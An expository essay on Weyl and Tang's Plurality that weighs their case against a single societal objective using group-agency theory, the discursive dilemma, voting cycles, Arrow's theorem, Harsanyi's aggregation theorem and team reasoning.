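# Plurality: Weyl and Tang on cooperation across difference without a single collective agent

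## What Weyl and Tang mean by plurality

Plurality is a view of society, and a program for technology, that the economist E. Glen Weyl and the Taiwanese technologist and former minister Audrey Tang put forward in a 2024 book of the same name. In their view society consists of many overlapping groups, each person belongs to several of them, and well-designed voting rules, funding rules and online tools can help people act together while they stay different. The definition in Plurality's *What is ⿻?*, the chapter that introduces the term, is shorter: "technology for collaboration across social difference". (The sign in the title is a Unicode character of overlapping squares, which the authors use as shorthand for the idea.)

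### A park that the majority does not want

People who want different things must still decide some matters together. In *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015), the law professor Eric Posner and Weyl imagine a community deciding whether to spend tax money on a park. The park would be worth $100 each to 10,000 residents, including elderly people and families with young children. Another 11,000 residents would each be $2 worse off if it were built. A majority vote would reject the park by 11,000 to 10,000, and the community would lose a net benefit of $978,000 ($1,000,000 in gains minus $22,000 in losses).

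A preference is an ordering of outcomes. In this case, one resident would rather have the park, and another would rather keep the money. The intensity of a preference is how much the outcome matters to that person, here $100 or $2. A ballot with one vote per person records the ordering but not the intensity. Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. Examples like this one use dollars instead, which is convenient but imperfect because $100 matters less to a rich resident than to a poor one.

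The park is a public good, meaning that many people can enjoy it at once and one person's visit doesn't use it up. People can free-ride on a public good by using it without helping to pay for it. If the town replaced the vote with a donation box, a resident's $50 would barely change the chance that the park gets funded, and the resident could use the park without donating if others paid. Each resident therefore has a reason to give little or nothing, and 10,000 people who all want the park may fail to fund it. The vote and the donation box are both mechanisms, which are sets of rules that turn what people report or pay into a collective decision.

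When a majority overrides a minority that has more at stake, it is usually called tyranny of the majority. Posner and Weyl find the phrase in John Adams, in Alexis de Tocqueville, who made it popular, and in John Stuart Mill. American writers usually have in mind one stable majority and one permanent victim, but Posner and Weyl use the phrase more widely. Suppose three people vote on a series of projects, each of which leaves two of them 100 better off and the third 300 worse off. Every project passes by two votes to one. If the three take turns losing, there is no permanent victim, but after three projects each of them is 100 worse off.

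Posner and Weyl argue that older remedies, such as supermajority rules and judicial review, give minorities either too little power or so much that government cannot act. The political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) share the second worry. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, they call it crucial to protect individual liberties and the democratic process, but are wary of institutions that empower minority groups over the majority. Posner and Weyl instead proposed quadratic voting, under which each additional vote on the same issue costs more than the last.

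### From Radical Markets to the book

Three years later the two published *Radical Markets*. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*, the book made five proposals, on property, voting, migrant labor, investment capital and personal data. After the book came out, Weyl founded a nonprofit, the RadicalxChange Foundation.

In *What is RadicalxChange?*, Weyl (2019) already rejected both atomic individualism and nationalist collectivism. He described a person's identity as a unique, changing pattern of commitments to several communities. According to the summary of a talk he gave that December, *Radical Exchange 2.0* (2019), the central mistake of *Radical Markets* was to assume "an atomized individual identity".

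The full argument followed a year later. Weyl (2020), in *Why I Am not a Market Radical*, traced the trouble to a standard premise that economists call quasi-linear utility. In symbols, the utility of person i is

u_i = v_i(x) + m_i

where x is the collective decision, v_i(x) is what that decision is worth to i in money, and m_i is the money that i has left afterwards. Nobody else's money appears in the formula. That is about right when most goods are private and each benefits a single person. *Radical Markets*, however, was largely about increasing returns, the situation in which people together achieve more than the sum of what they could achieve apart. People who share a city, an employer or a household have reason to care how much money the others have, because some of it will go to things they use in common. For a couple who consume most things jointly, a dollar for one is nearly a dollar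 for the other.

Weyl gives the example of an art auction with four bidders. Two are colleagues who would hang the work in the same New York office. The third is a public gallery in the city, to which both colleagues give money, and the fourth is the government of a developing country that believes the work should be returned there. The four formally compete on equal terms, but each colleague would be nearly as happy for the other to win and would much prefer the gallery to the foreign government, so three loosely allied bidders are in effect competing against one.

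He concluded that a good mechanism needs information about its participants' relationships as well as their bids, and that the main difficulty is people's tendency to favor their own group, more than selfishness. He made the same criticism of quadratic voting, which treats every voter as equally distant from every other. He still called many of the book's ideas fundamental advances, continued to support experiments with them, and knew of no large-scale harm from their use. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the blockchain network Ethereum and has worked with Weyl, describes a similar change in his own thinking in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). He observes that many mechanisms work perfectly when people choose independently but fail once they coordinate outside the rules.

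Weyl's *Why I Am a Pluralist* (2022) gave the new position its name. In it, he says he learned most from his fellow board members at RadicalxChange, including Tang. Tang had been using the word Plurality for a technological agenda since 2016. That year Tang also joined Taiwan's government, first as minister without portfolio and then, from 2022 to 2024, as the first Minister of Digital Affairs, according to Columbia SIPA's biography *Audrey Tang*. The Mandarin word for "digital" in the ministerial title, 數位 (shuwei), also means "plural" when applied to people. Tang brought the partnership years of practice with online public consultation, which Weyl's theory lacked.

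The book lists "the Plurality Community" as a third author. In *Before You Read*, Weyl and Tang credit dozens of contributors with most of the work. They wrote the book openly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and released it into the public domain. According to RadicalxChange's *Participatory governance for the age of AI*, it inspired Team Mirai, an independent Japanese party that won eleven parliamentary seats in 2026.

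### Two senses of pluralism, and their opposite

Weyl defines pluralism as a social philosophy that recognizes a diversity of groups and cultural systems and tries to help them flourish and cooperate. In the essay, he reserves "Plurality" for the technology that would support this philosophy, but in the book, he and Tang use the word for both. There it covers a description of society as made up of intersecting affiliations, which they associate with the philosopher Hannah Arendt; the judgment that diversity fuels progress when a society can keep it from erupting into conflict, which they associate with the political philosopher Danielle Allen; and the technological program, which they associate with Tang.

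Weyl's pluralism has an institutional side and an epistemic side. Institutional pluralism concerns who counts when people design a constitution, a voting rule or a market. It holds that groups matter in their own right and that no single group is central, not even the nation-state or humanity as a whole. Weyl calls the opposite view monism, which recognizes only isolated individuals, a single whole, or both. A free-marketeer who sees only individuals and a nationalist who sees only the nation are both monists. In 2020 Weyl complained that economists tend to combine both forms, picturing separate individuals and a single State that arranges incentives to maximize some total of well-being, with little of importance in between. Weyl and Tang's book calls this combination "monist atomism" and attributes it to both of the rival visions they oppose: Technocracy, which would hand decisions to one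 rational, artificially intelligent planning system, and Libertarianism, which makes the individual sovereign.

In Plurality's *Connected Society*, Weyl and Tang criticize monist institutions, including private property, state-issued identity and one-person-one-vote, but grant that governments had good reasons for adopting them. These institutions were simple, worked at scale and let strangers deal with one another. Administrators could hardly have run national pensions, for example, without one flat list of who was entitled to what.

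Epistemic pluralism is the view that no single rational method can identify the best social order. It relies instead on many traditions of thought that meet and borrow from one another. Weyl points to his own discipline, economics, where specialists in public finance essentially rule out market power while specialists in industrial organization rule out inequality. When scholars do bridge two fields, they usually create a separate third one, such as behavioral economics alongside economics and psychology. Weyl also cites Esperanto, which he once spoke and which never came close to proving better than the languages people already had.

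The language case is the stronger of the two, because nobody can say what an optimal language for every context would be like. The sciences are a harder case for Weyl, because fields with inconsistent premises may each be using a simplified model of the same world. A scientist who thinks so can accept every fact in Weyl's survey and still hope for a unified account. Weyl replies that the obstacles to unifying languages are even greater between academic fields, but this is more an analogy than an argument. Buterin more modestly suggests using a patchwork of models and stretching none of them beyond its natural range. That version is easier to defend and probably enough for designing institutions, but the bolder version matters more for Weyl and Tang's case against giving a society one objective.

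### Five principles

Weyl distills his position into five principles, which he means for institutions and for fields of knowledge alike.

Recognition gives a group standing beyond the sum of its members. The United States Senate, for example, recognizes states by giving each one two seats, whatever its population. Weyl admits that small states may not be the minorities most in need of protection, since Americans divide more by religion, race, and whether they live in the city or the country. He would recognize more divisions, whereas most reformers would abolish the ones already in the constitution.

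Subsidiarity means leaving each decision to the most local group able to handle it. In 2019 Weyl defined the right level in two ways, as the lowest that captures the crucial spillovers or the highest that is flexible enough to accommodate important local differences. He expects any real arrangement to fit both imperfectly. The right level may not appear on a political map. When a factory pollutes a river, for example, one town is too small to deal with it and the nation is too large, and the people with a common interest live along the water. The philosopher John Dewey, on whom Weyl and Tang draw heavily, called such people a public.

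Neutrality requires common rules that no group has reason to see as rigged in another's favor. The early internet comes close, because universities and government bodies ran different networks but agreed on shared protocols that let them all exchange data. Some pluralists reject this principle and offer certain groups toleration instead of equality.

Under Weyl's principle of cooperation across diversity, support from people in different groups counts for more than equally strong support from the same number of similar people. Suppose two proposals each have 1,000 equally keen supporters. The first proposal's supporters all belong to one congregation, while the second's come from congregations, unions and neighborhoods that seldom agree. Weyl's principle gives the second more weight. One of his reasons is statistical. People in a close group tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement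 is weaker evidence than agreement among people with little in common.

Adaptation means the list of recognized groups changes as society does. Railroads connected people who would never otherwise have met and gave them shared problems, such as tariffs and safety, that their existing governments were poorly suited to handle. Dewey thought a real democracy must let new publics form around new problems like these. Many pluralists, especially conservatives, would prefer a fixed list. Weyl thinks pluralism must adapt to survive against more dynamic philosophies.

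### Corporatism, fixed power-sharing and relativism

Reactionaries, religious conservatives and cultural relativists have all found uses for pluralism, and Weyl adds three qualifications to keep his distance from them.

The first, which he calls dynamism, is that the set of groups must be free to evolve. Lebanon, by contrast, divides positions of power among religious communities by constitutional formula, an arrangement political scientists call consociational. It encourages the communities to work together, but a group can keep its old share of power after its share of the vote has fallen, and citizens who identify with no listed group have no obvious place.

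The second, self-government, means that groups answer to the individuals in them, though Weyl does not rank individuals above groups. In this he differs from corporatism, which represents people through their industry or occupation. The most ambitious attempt at corporatism was under Mussolini, when the statistician Corrado Gini led the design of a chamber, organized mainly by industry, that replaced Italy's parliament. Groups were represented in that system, but in fascist and corporatist thought their internal structure is usually authoritarian.

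The remaining qualification is cooperation. Weyl wants groups to reach rough consensus on common goals, whereas a relativist can be content to leave each group with its own truth and purposes.

The position is still loosely defined, and Weyl concedes that "majority rule" and "capitalism" convey more clearly what their supporters want. He worries that experts will design rules that look neutral but serve the experts themselves. He hopes that a small number of rules will work well under many assumptions, which would give experts less room to do this. He also worries that plural rules may be too complicated for the public to accept as legitimate, but answers that the compromises in the US Constitution must have seemed opaque at the time. Both replies are predictions that can be confirmed only by seeing how particular rules perform.

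### Groups with standing, none of them final

Weyl and Tang see groups as being of fundamental interest, and as more than vehicles for their members' purposes. They also hold that no group, however large, has final authority over the others. This is more radical than the position of many liberals, who accept federalism or minority rights as useful ways of serving individuals.

These two claims would conflict if every group demanded its members' exclusive loyalty, as some nations do. In Plurality, Weyl and Tang avoid this conflict with an idea from Georg Simmel, a founder of sociology. In a village where people work, worship and relax with the same kin, identity is mostly collective. In a city, a person works with one group, worships with another and cheers for a team with a third. The more groups there are, the less likely it is that anyone else belongs to exactly the same ones. On this account,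 individuality comes from group life and increases as groups multiply. The corresponding danger, which Weyl had identified in 2019, is that one community monopolizes a person's identity.

The groups also overlap without one containing the other. Plurality's *Living in a ⿻ World* gives the example of American Catholics, who make up only about 6% of the world's Catholics and about 23% of Americans. Similarly, a corporation is a player in global competition, but it is also a game played by its employees, managers, shareholders and customers, each with ties to other groups outside. Weyl and Tang see no reason to expect that the results of such a game will often "cohere as preferences". In their scheme, a company, a church or a country can therefore merit recognition without having one consistent set of aims.

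## What makes a group a single agent

Weyl and Tang's position implies that people can cooperate well without merging into one agent with one set of goals. Testing that idea requires a standard for when a group is a single agent, and most ways of acting together don't meet that standard.

### Four ways of acting together

Everyone in a park runs for the same gazebo because each person believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Minds Online, a site for philosophy of mind, takes this example of parallel action from the philosopher John Searle. Parallel action can have large effects that nobody planned. In *Cooperation*, the philosopher Jules Salomone-Sehr describes investors who each sell their shares in a company for their own reasons and together make it insolvent.

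People can coordinate while pursuing separate interests when each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Drivers keep to the same side of the road because each wants to avoid a crash. *Team agency and conditional games* (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019) gives a simple model in which two players each choose heads or tails and both win if they match. Both choosing heads and both choosing tails are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In experiments people tend to settle on heads, so they succeed together while each still pursues a private payoff.

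*Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* (Blomberg, 2021) uses the example of two people cooking dinner together to explain the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account of joint action. Each cook intends that they make dinner, and intends this to happen through both their intentions and through plans that fit together. If one cook handcuffs the other to a broken oven door to keep it shut, dinner may still get made, but the two have not cooperated. When they do cooperate, they do not form a third agent.

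A group agent is an agent in addition to its members, with beliefs and goals that may differ from theirs. The usual example is a profit-seeking company, whose employees need not share its goal or have any goal in common. Salomone-Sehr points out that people on an assembly line can cooperate without caring about the firm's profits or knowing what their own part is for. On his account, cooperation requires only that people coordinate without undermining anyone's agency, for instance through coercion or exploitation. If he is right, large organizations can run on cooperation that needs neither a shared intention nor a group agent, which would support Weyl and Tang's case.

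### List and Pettit's conditions

The most widely used account of group agency comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. As List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it, an agent must meet at least three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of desires or goals.
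- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

The conditions don't require a brain or consciousness. To decide whether something meets them, List follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether observers can explain and predict its behavior by treating it as an agent. This works for a firm, which economists model as maximizing profit, and for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which scholars model as strategic players. It doesn't work for a volcano or for the pedestrians who happen to be on a street. It also doesn't work for workers on strike or villagers who jointly provide a public good. List says these individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions and all benefit.

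He adds that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply about what it should do. A party divided into factions can still act as one agent in parliament. Diversity among members therefore does not prove that Weyl and Tang's rules avoid creating a group agent.

### Three judges and a contract

A group that forms its beliefs by majority vote can contradict itself even if no member does. List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a case from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

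| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge reasons correctly, yet majorities find that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and deduces liability from them, but wins if it votes only on liability.

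List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a two-to-one majority accepts each premise.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of rational individual judgments, treat all members alike, and decide each question solely from the members' answers to it, using the same rule for every question. No such procedure can guarantee that the group answers every question, avoids contradiction and accepts whatever follows from its answers. According to Mongin (2018), other theorems soon superseded this one, but the basic conflict remained.

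A group can avoid contradictory judgments by giving something up. It can appoint a person or a board to settle contradictions, as companies in effect do. It can give some questions priority, as the court does when it votes only on the premises. It can also deliberate until its members can be ordered from left to right so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the group the judgments of the member in the middle.

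A group may also require more than a bare majority and leave a question open when no answer gets enough votes. With three questions, a threshold above two thirds rules out contradiction. Fewer than a third of the members reject each accepted answer, so at least one member accepts all of them, and because that member is consistent, the accepted answers are too. However, a higher threshold can leave the group undecided. In a court of three, only a unanimous vote exceeds two thirds, so the judges in the table would decide nothing.

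A group that claims to pursue a purpose has more trouble living with contradictions than a social club does. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defense spending, and in September not to cut spending elsewhere. Each decision had majority support, but the party cannot carry out all three without borrowing. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group with declared purposes will face this problem and will have to impose consistency at the level of the group. To do so, it must sometimes overrule a majority of its own members, which is why he credits such groups with minds of their own.

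### Cycles, and how to exploit them

Majority voting can make a group's goals inconsistent, as well as its beliefs. Suppose three council members must choose between a library, a swimming pool and a bus line, and rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Library | Pool | Bus |
| Member 2 | Pool | Bus | Library |
| Member 3 | Bus | Library | Pool |

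Members 1 and 3 prefer the library to the pool. Members 1 and 2 prefer the pool to the bus. We would expect an individual with those two preferences to prefer the library to the bus, but members 2 and 3 prefer the bus to the library. The majority preferences form a cycle, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whatever the council chooses, some of its members have the power to replace it with something they prefer, as the political scientist Thomas Schwartz observes in *Cycles and Social Choice*.

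Whoever controls the order of votes can use the cycle to get the result they want. In the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, *order order* explains the method and notes that cycles are not common in practice. In the council's case, a chair who wants the bus line starts with a vote between the library and the pool. The library wins, then loses to the bus line. A chair who wants the library starts with the pool against the bus line, and one who wants the pool starts with the bus line against the library.

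Members who look ahead can defeat the first of these plans. They know that the library would lose to the bus in the second round and that the pool would beat it, so the first vote is effectively between the bus and the pool. Members 1 and 2 therefore back the pool, which wins. But a chair who expects this can still get the bus line by putting the pool against the bus first and saving the library for last. With these three options and rankings, the chair can get any of the options even when members vote strategically. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* explains that when there are more options, strategic voting can prevent the chair from getting some of them.

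An outsider could exploit the council too. Suppose the council has planned a library, and a contractor offers to switch the plan to a bus line for a small fee, then to the pool for another fee, and then back to the library for a third. A majority prefers each change, so the council accepts all three offers and ends up with its original plan, having paid three fees. It could foresee this and refuse the first offer, but it would then be following a policy that does not come from its pairwise votes.

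Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved that a different voting procedure would not remove the underlying problem. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following:

- produce a ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people submit;
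- rank one option above another whenever everyone does;
- rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two;
- avoid making one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Some readers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others answer that a procedure can be reasonable without meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's framework uses only people's rankings and ignores how strongly they feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A rule that records intensity, such as quadratic voting, falls outside that framework, but recording intensity does not by itself make a group's choices coherent.

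### Harsanyi's argument for a single objective

The strongest argument for unity comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 assumed that a group's preferences were already coherent and asked what form they must take. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) present his proof with minimal mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

Harsanyi's proof covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The proof has three premises. First, every member ranks gambles by expected utility. Second, the group does too, with its own utility function. Third, the group respects unanimity, which means that if one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for some member, it is better for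 the group.

It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of member i and wᵢ is a fixed positive number, the weight that member i receives.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each one's utility scale can run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, meaning that an apple is exactly as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s. On the group's scale, two coconuts count as 0 and two bananas as 1.

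Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Since neither of them has a reason to prefer one toss, the group must be indifferent too. Its expected utilities for the two tosses are therefore equal:

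½W(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that W, the group's utility for the pair of good fruits, is the sum of its utilities for each good fruit alone. When Bob gets a coconut for certain, only Ann's outcome varies, so by unanimity the group follows her preferences. If w is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, Ann's apple contributes a × w. By the same reasoning, Bob's strawberry contributes s × v, where v is the group's utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut. So W = wa + vs. If a is 0.6, s is 0.8 and both weights are 0.5, the group's utility for the pair is 0.7.

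The result matters in practice because the weights are fixed. Suppose a town counts Ann's utility double when it decides about parks and Bob's double when it decides about roads. It approves a park that raises Ann's utility by 1 unit and lowers Bob's by 1.5, because 2 × 1 − 1.5 is positive. For the same reason, it approves a road that raises Bob's utility by 1 unit and lowers Ann's by 1.5. If each person's gains and losses add up, the two decisions together leave both of them half a unit worse off. With one set of weights for both decisions, the town could never approve a package that makes everyone worse off.

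However, Harsanyi's proof does not determine the size of the weights. A town that gave Ann 99 times as much weight as Bob would satisfy every premise. People who accept the argument may therefore still disagree about how much each person's interests should count.

They may also reject a premise. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, and is indifferent about which patient receives it. If the hospital maximizes expected utility, it must also be indifferent between picking one patient and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer. Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967. It applies more to groups than to individuals, because individuals seldom need to be fair among their own possible futures.

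Other critics accept unanimity about outcomes but not about gambles. A gamble may look slightly better to each person beforehand and yet be certain to leave one of them very badly off. Agreement may also rest on conflicting beliefs. Two people who bet on different horses both want the bet, but only because at least one is mistaken. Several economists found that Harsanyi's result breaks down when members hold different beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler recovered it by limiting the unanimity condition. In their version, the group's beliefs and utility are each a weighted combination of its members', so the group has a single view of the world as well as a single objective.

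Pluralists have most reason to question the premise of completeness, the requirement in standard expected utility theory that everyone can compare any two prospects. A resident may be unable to say whether a quiet street is better than, worse than or equal to a shorter commute. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow for such gaps in both individual and social preferences. They obtain a set of weighted sums instead of a single one, which leaves some options unranked. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle for cases in which some members reserve judgment, and find a corresponding weighted sum for each combination of the members' possible utility functions. Incomplete preferences therefore weaken the case for a single objective, but weighted sums remain relevant.

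The best-known objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's utility numbers describe preferences over gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) record Sen's conclusion that the theorem is hardly relevant to social ethics. Even if Sen is right, the theorem still bears on group agency, because a group with a single utility function has a single set of goals, whether or not those goals are good.

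### Asking what "we" should do

People can also pursue a common goal without a formal procedure for combining their preferences. The economist Michael Bacharach called one way of doing this "team reasoning". Robert Sugden also developed the idea. After Bacharach died in 2002, Sugden and Natalie Gold edited and completed his unfinished book on the subject.

Bacharach's main example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. High looks obvious, and people readily choose it, but standard game theory gives no clear answer to a player who asks only "What should I do?" Each player's best choice is to match the other, who faces the same problem.

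A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead. In Hofmeyr and Ross's account, the player finds the combination of choices that is best for the team, here both choosing High, and then carries out their own part in it. Bacharach thought that in doing this the player adopts the team's payoff in place of a private one and comes to see themselves as part of the agent that is choosing. He found the same pattern in football's offside trap, in which the defenders all run forward at once to leave the attackers offside.

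Team reasoners need not assume that everyone else reasons the same way. Suppose each Hi-Lo player reasons as a team member with probability p and otherwise plays Low. A team plan to play High gives each player an expected payoff of 2p² + (1 − p)², while a plan to play Low guarantees each player 1. A sensible team therefore chooses High only when p is above two thirds.

Acting as a team doesn't require a lasting group agent. Hofmeyr and Ross say that people switch between individual and team points of view and can compare the choices they would make from each. They also think people often act for a team out of habit, without reasoning about it. Blomberg examines theories in which partners merely think of themselves as if they were parts of one agent. He argues that thinking this way isn't enough for cooperation, because a person could do so and still physically force the others to play their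 parts.

But team reasoning needs a ranking of outcomes for the team. In Hi-Lo the ranking is obvious because both players want the same thing. The three council members could all ask what "we" should build and still have no answer, because their preferences form a cycle. Team reasoning explains how people act on a common goal once they have one, but not how people with different goals arrive at one.

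### Three tests

List and Pettit's conditions and Harsanyi's theorem suggest three tests for whether a group has become a single agent. A group can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree.

One test is whether the group's goals are consistent across decisions. The council with its cycle fails, and so does the party whose promises cannot all be kept. Harsanyi's fixed weights give the strictest version of the test. The town with Ann and Bob fails that version, even though its park policy and its road policy are each coherent. Disagreement among members doesn't by itself make a group fail. A group can also pass without its goals belonging to everyone, since a dictator can make a group perfectly consistent.

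A group must also be able to form plans and carry them out, which means choosing a series of steps, dividing up the work and adjusting when something goes wrong. An opinion poll might rank a nation's wishes perfectly, but the people who answered it have no means of acting on the result together. Defenders who spring an offside trap can carry out a plan, though only for a few seconds at a time.

The last test is whether the group tends to preserve itself and its goals. List and Pettit's conditions do not require this. A hiring committee can reach a judgment that none of its members holds, act on it and then disband without resistance. A church that screens new clergy for their doctrine, or a ruling party that rewrites the election law to stay in office, is harder to reform or dissolve, and so harder to reconcile with Weyl's requirement that groups stay free to evolve. A group's survival does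 not settle whether it has this tendency, because the members of a club may each keep it going for private reasons. Procedures that protect the group's aims whoever its members are would be a stronger sign.

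## The case against giving a society one objective

Weyl and Tang think people who design institutions should not begin with a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole society. Economists often do begin there, and Harsanyi's theorem specifies the form the rule must take to be coherent and respect unanimity. Weyl and Tang argue that groups often lack consistent goals, that people discover what is good by cooperating, and that nobody is in a position to pursue the welfare of everyone.

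### Companies and countries as games

Weyl and Tang claim that a company is both a player and a game, so its conduct need not "cohere as preferences". The claim rests on a basic idea in game theory, that an outcome depends on how the players respond to one another and may be one that none of them wanted. A delivery company might pay its sales staff for new customers and its dispatchers for saving fuel. The sales staff promise delivery in two days, but the dispatchers hold each truck until it is full, so parcels take four. Both departments respond sensibly to their incentives, yet no stable ranking of speed against cost explains what the company does.

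Plurality emphasizes that the games also intersect, because employees bring outside loyalties to work. Countries are also hard to separate. A trade negotiation between two governments is also a contest between exporters and unions within each country, and some of the exporters operate in both countries.

This argument shows that a group's coherence needs an explanation, but not that coherence is rare. The delivery company could appoint a manager to decide how much fuel a day's delay is worth, and List counts firms among his examples of group agents. The argument also does not apply to a planner who ignores companies and adds up individuals' utilities. To answer that planner, Weyl and Tang need Simmel's view that people get many of their goals from the groups they join. If joining a union or a church changes what a person wants, the sum the planner calculated last year may no longer describe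 anyone's goals.

### Optimizing too early

Plurality's *Collaborative Technology and Democracy* borrows a warning from programmers, who call premature optimization "the root of all evil". A programmer may spend a week speeding up one routine, only to learn that the finished program doesn't need it. (The book credits the phrase to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, though it is better known from a 1974 paper by Donald Knuth.)

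Weyl and Tang fear that a society will make a mistake if it fixes its measure of success before it knows what its members could achieve together. They argue that the more deeply people cooperate with others unlike themselves, the more likely they are to find fault with their first idea of the good. Their main example is the economic theory that markets are optimal. The proofs of this theory depend on very simple assumptions, and people have often used the proofs to cut short the search for institutions that could handle increasing returns or limited information.

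*Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) adds an example from economic policy. In the mid-twentieth century, governments used the historical relationship between unemployment and inflation to steer the economy toward full employment. Businesses began to anticipate the policy, the relationship broke down, and in the 1970s both unemployment and inflation were high. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This example shows the danger of relying on a convenient measurement, but a government could learn that lesson and still have a single objective.

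A defender of social welfare functions can also reply that an objective may allow for learning. Suppose a town must use its riverfront as either a port or a park. Its residents will come to value only one of these, and each is equally likely. The right choice is worth 10 units of welfare and the wrong one is worth nothing, so building either now has an expected value of 5. If waiting a year lowers welfare by 1 unit but reveals the right choice, waiting has an expected value of 9, so a town that maximizes expected welfare will wait.

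But this town could list what it might learn and give each possibility a probability. Weyl and Tang are thinking of discoveries that nobody could have listed, such as a way of life that appears only after two communities have worked together for years. Their argument is strong against a simple, fixed objective but weaker against one that its makers can revise. A revisable objective, however, gives less definite instructions.

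### The view from nowhere

According to Weyl and Tang, maximizing a society's welfare would require a "view from nowhere" and influence everywhere, and they liken the attempt to playing God. People act from and for particular communities. A mayor answers to voters and a bishop to a church, and neither can do much outside their own sphere. They argue that nobody in a position to adopt a tool will want one that looks good only from a universal standpoint.

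This is a persuasive point about adoption, since a plan to relieve a region's traffic by sending trucks through one suburb needs support from people in that suburb. It is less convincing as an objection to having any overall standard, because the suburb's council can ask which plan would be best for the region without claiming to run it.

Weyl and Tang are equally wary of building whatever engages people and hoping that good will follow. They think Google, Facebook and Amazon brought features of ordinary social life online without being guided by broader public goals. They propose that designers instead build tools for the goals of particular groups, from families to nations, and expect each tool to fail partly because of what its model leaves out. On the same terms, they allow designers to reform markets with social welfare in mind. Plurality's *⿻ Voting* even recommends quadratic voting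 as a way to achieve "the greatest good for the greatest number".

These tools share a principle of cooperation across difference. A good tool allows more cooperation and consensus while making space for more diversity. Weyl and Tang say that this principle is too broad to formulate as a consistent objective function. One of their examples is approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most votes wins. The winner has wide support, and small parties can run without splitting the vote. A far more speculative example is a direct link between brains, which might let children share what they imagine without having to write or draw it. But approval voting could reward mediocrity, and brain links could be used to manipulate people.

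### Wholes worth more than the sum of their parts

Weyl and Tang use "supermodularity" to mean increasing returns, the extra value that people create by acting together. The mathematical definition is slightly stricter and requires that a newcomer add at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it.

Suppose four neighbors set up a private telephone line, and each pair that can call each other gains a combined $10 a month. Two neighbors make one pair, worth $10. Three make three pairs, worth $30, and four make six pairs, worth $60. The second neighbor to join adds $10, the third adds $20 and the fourth adds $30.

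Siddarth, Prewitt and Weyl, in *Beyond Public and Private*, explain why such goods are a problem for markets. An efficient market pays each contributor their marginal product, the value that would be lost without them. If any one of the four neighbors left, the line's value would fall from $60 to $30, so each has a marginal product of $30. Paying all four would cost $120, twice what the line is worth. If the line worked only with all four connected, each neighbor's marginal product would be the full $60, and paying them all would cost $240. The neighbors therefore need a way to share the costs and benefits that markets alone do not supply.

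The example adds up dollars, whereas Weyl and Tang want the people who cooperate to define gains by their own norms and values. If two communities measure gains differently, there is no obvious way to add up their separate gains and compare the total with what they achieve together. Weyl and Tang could use a weaker standard, that each community judges the joint result better than what it could do alone. That standard doesn't require adding up gains across people, but many different results may meet it.

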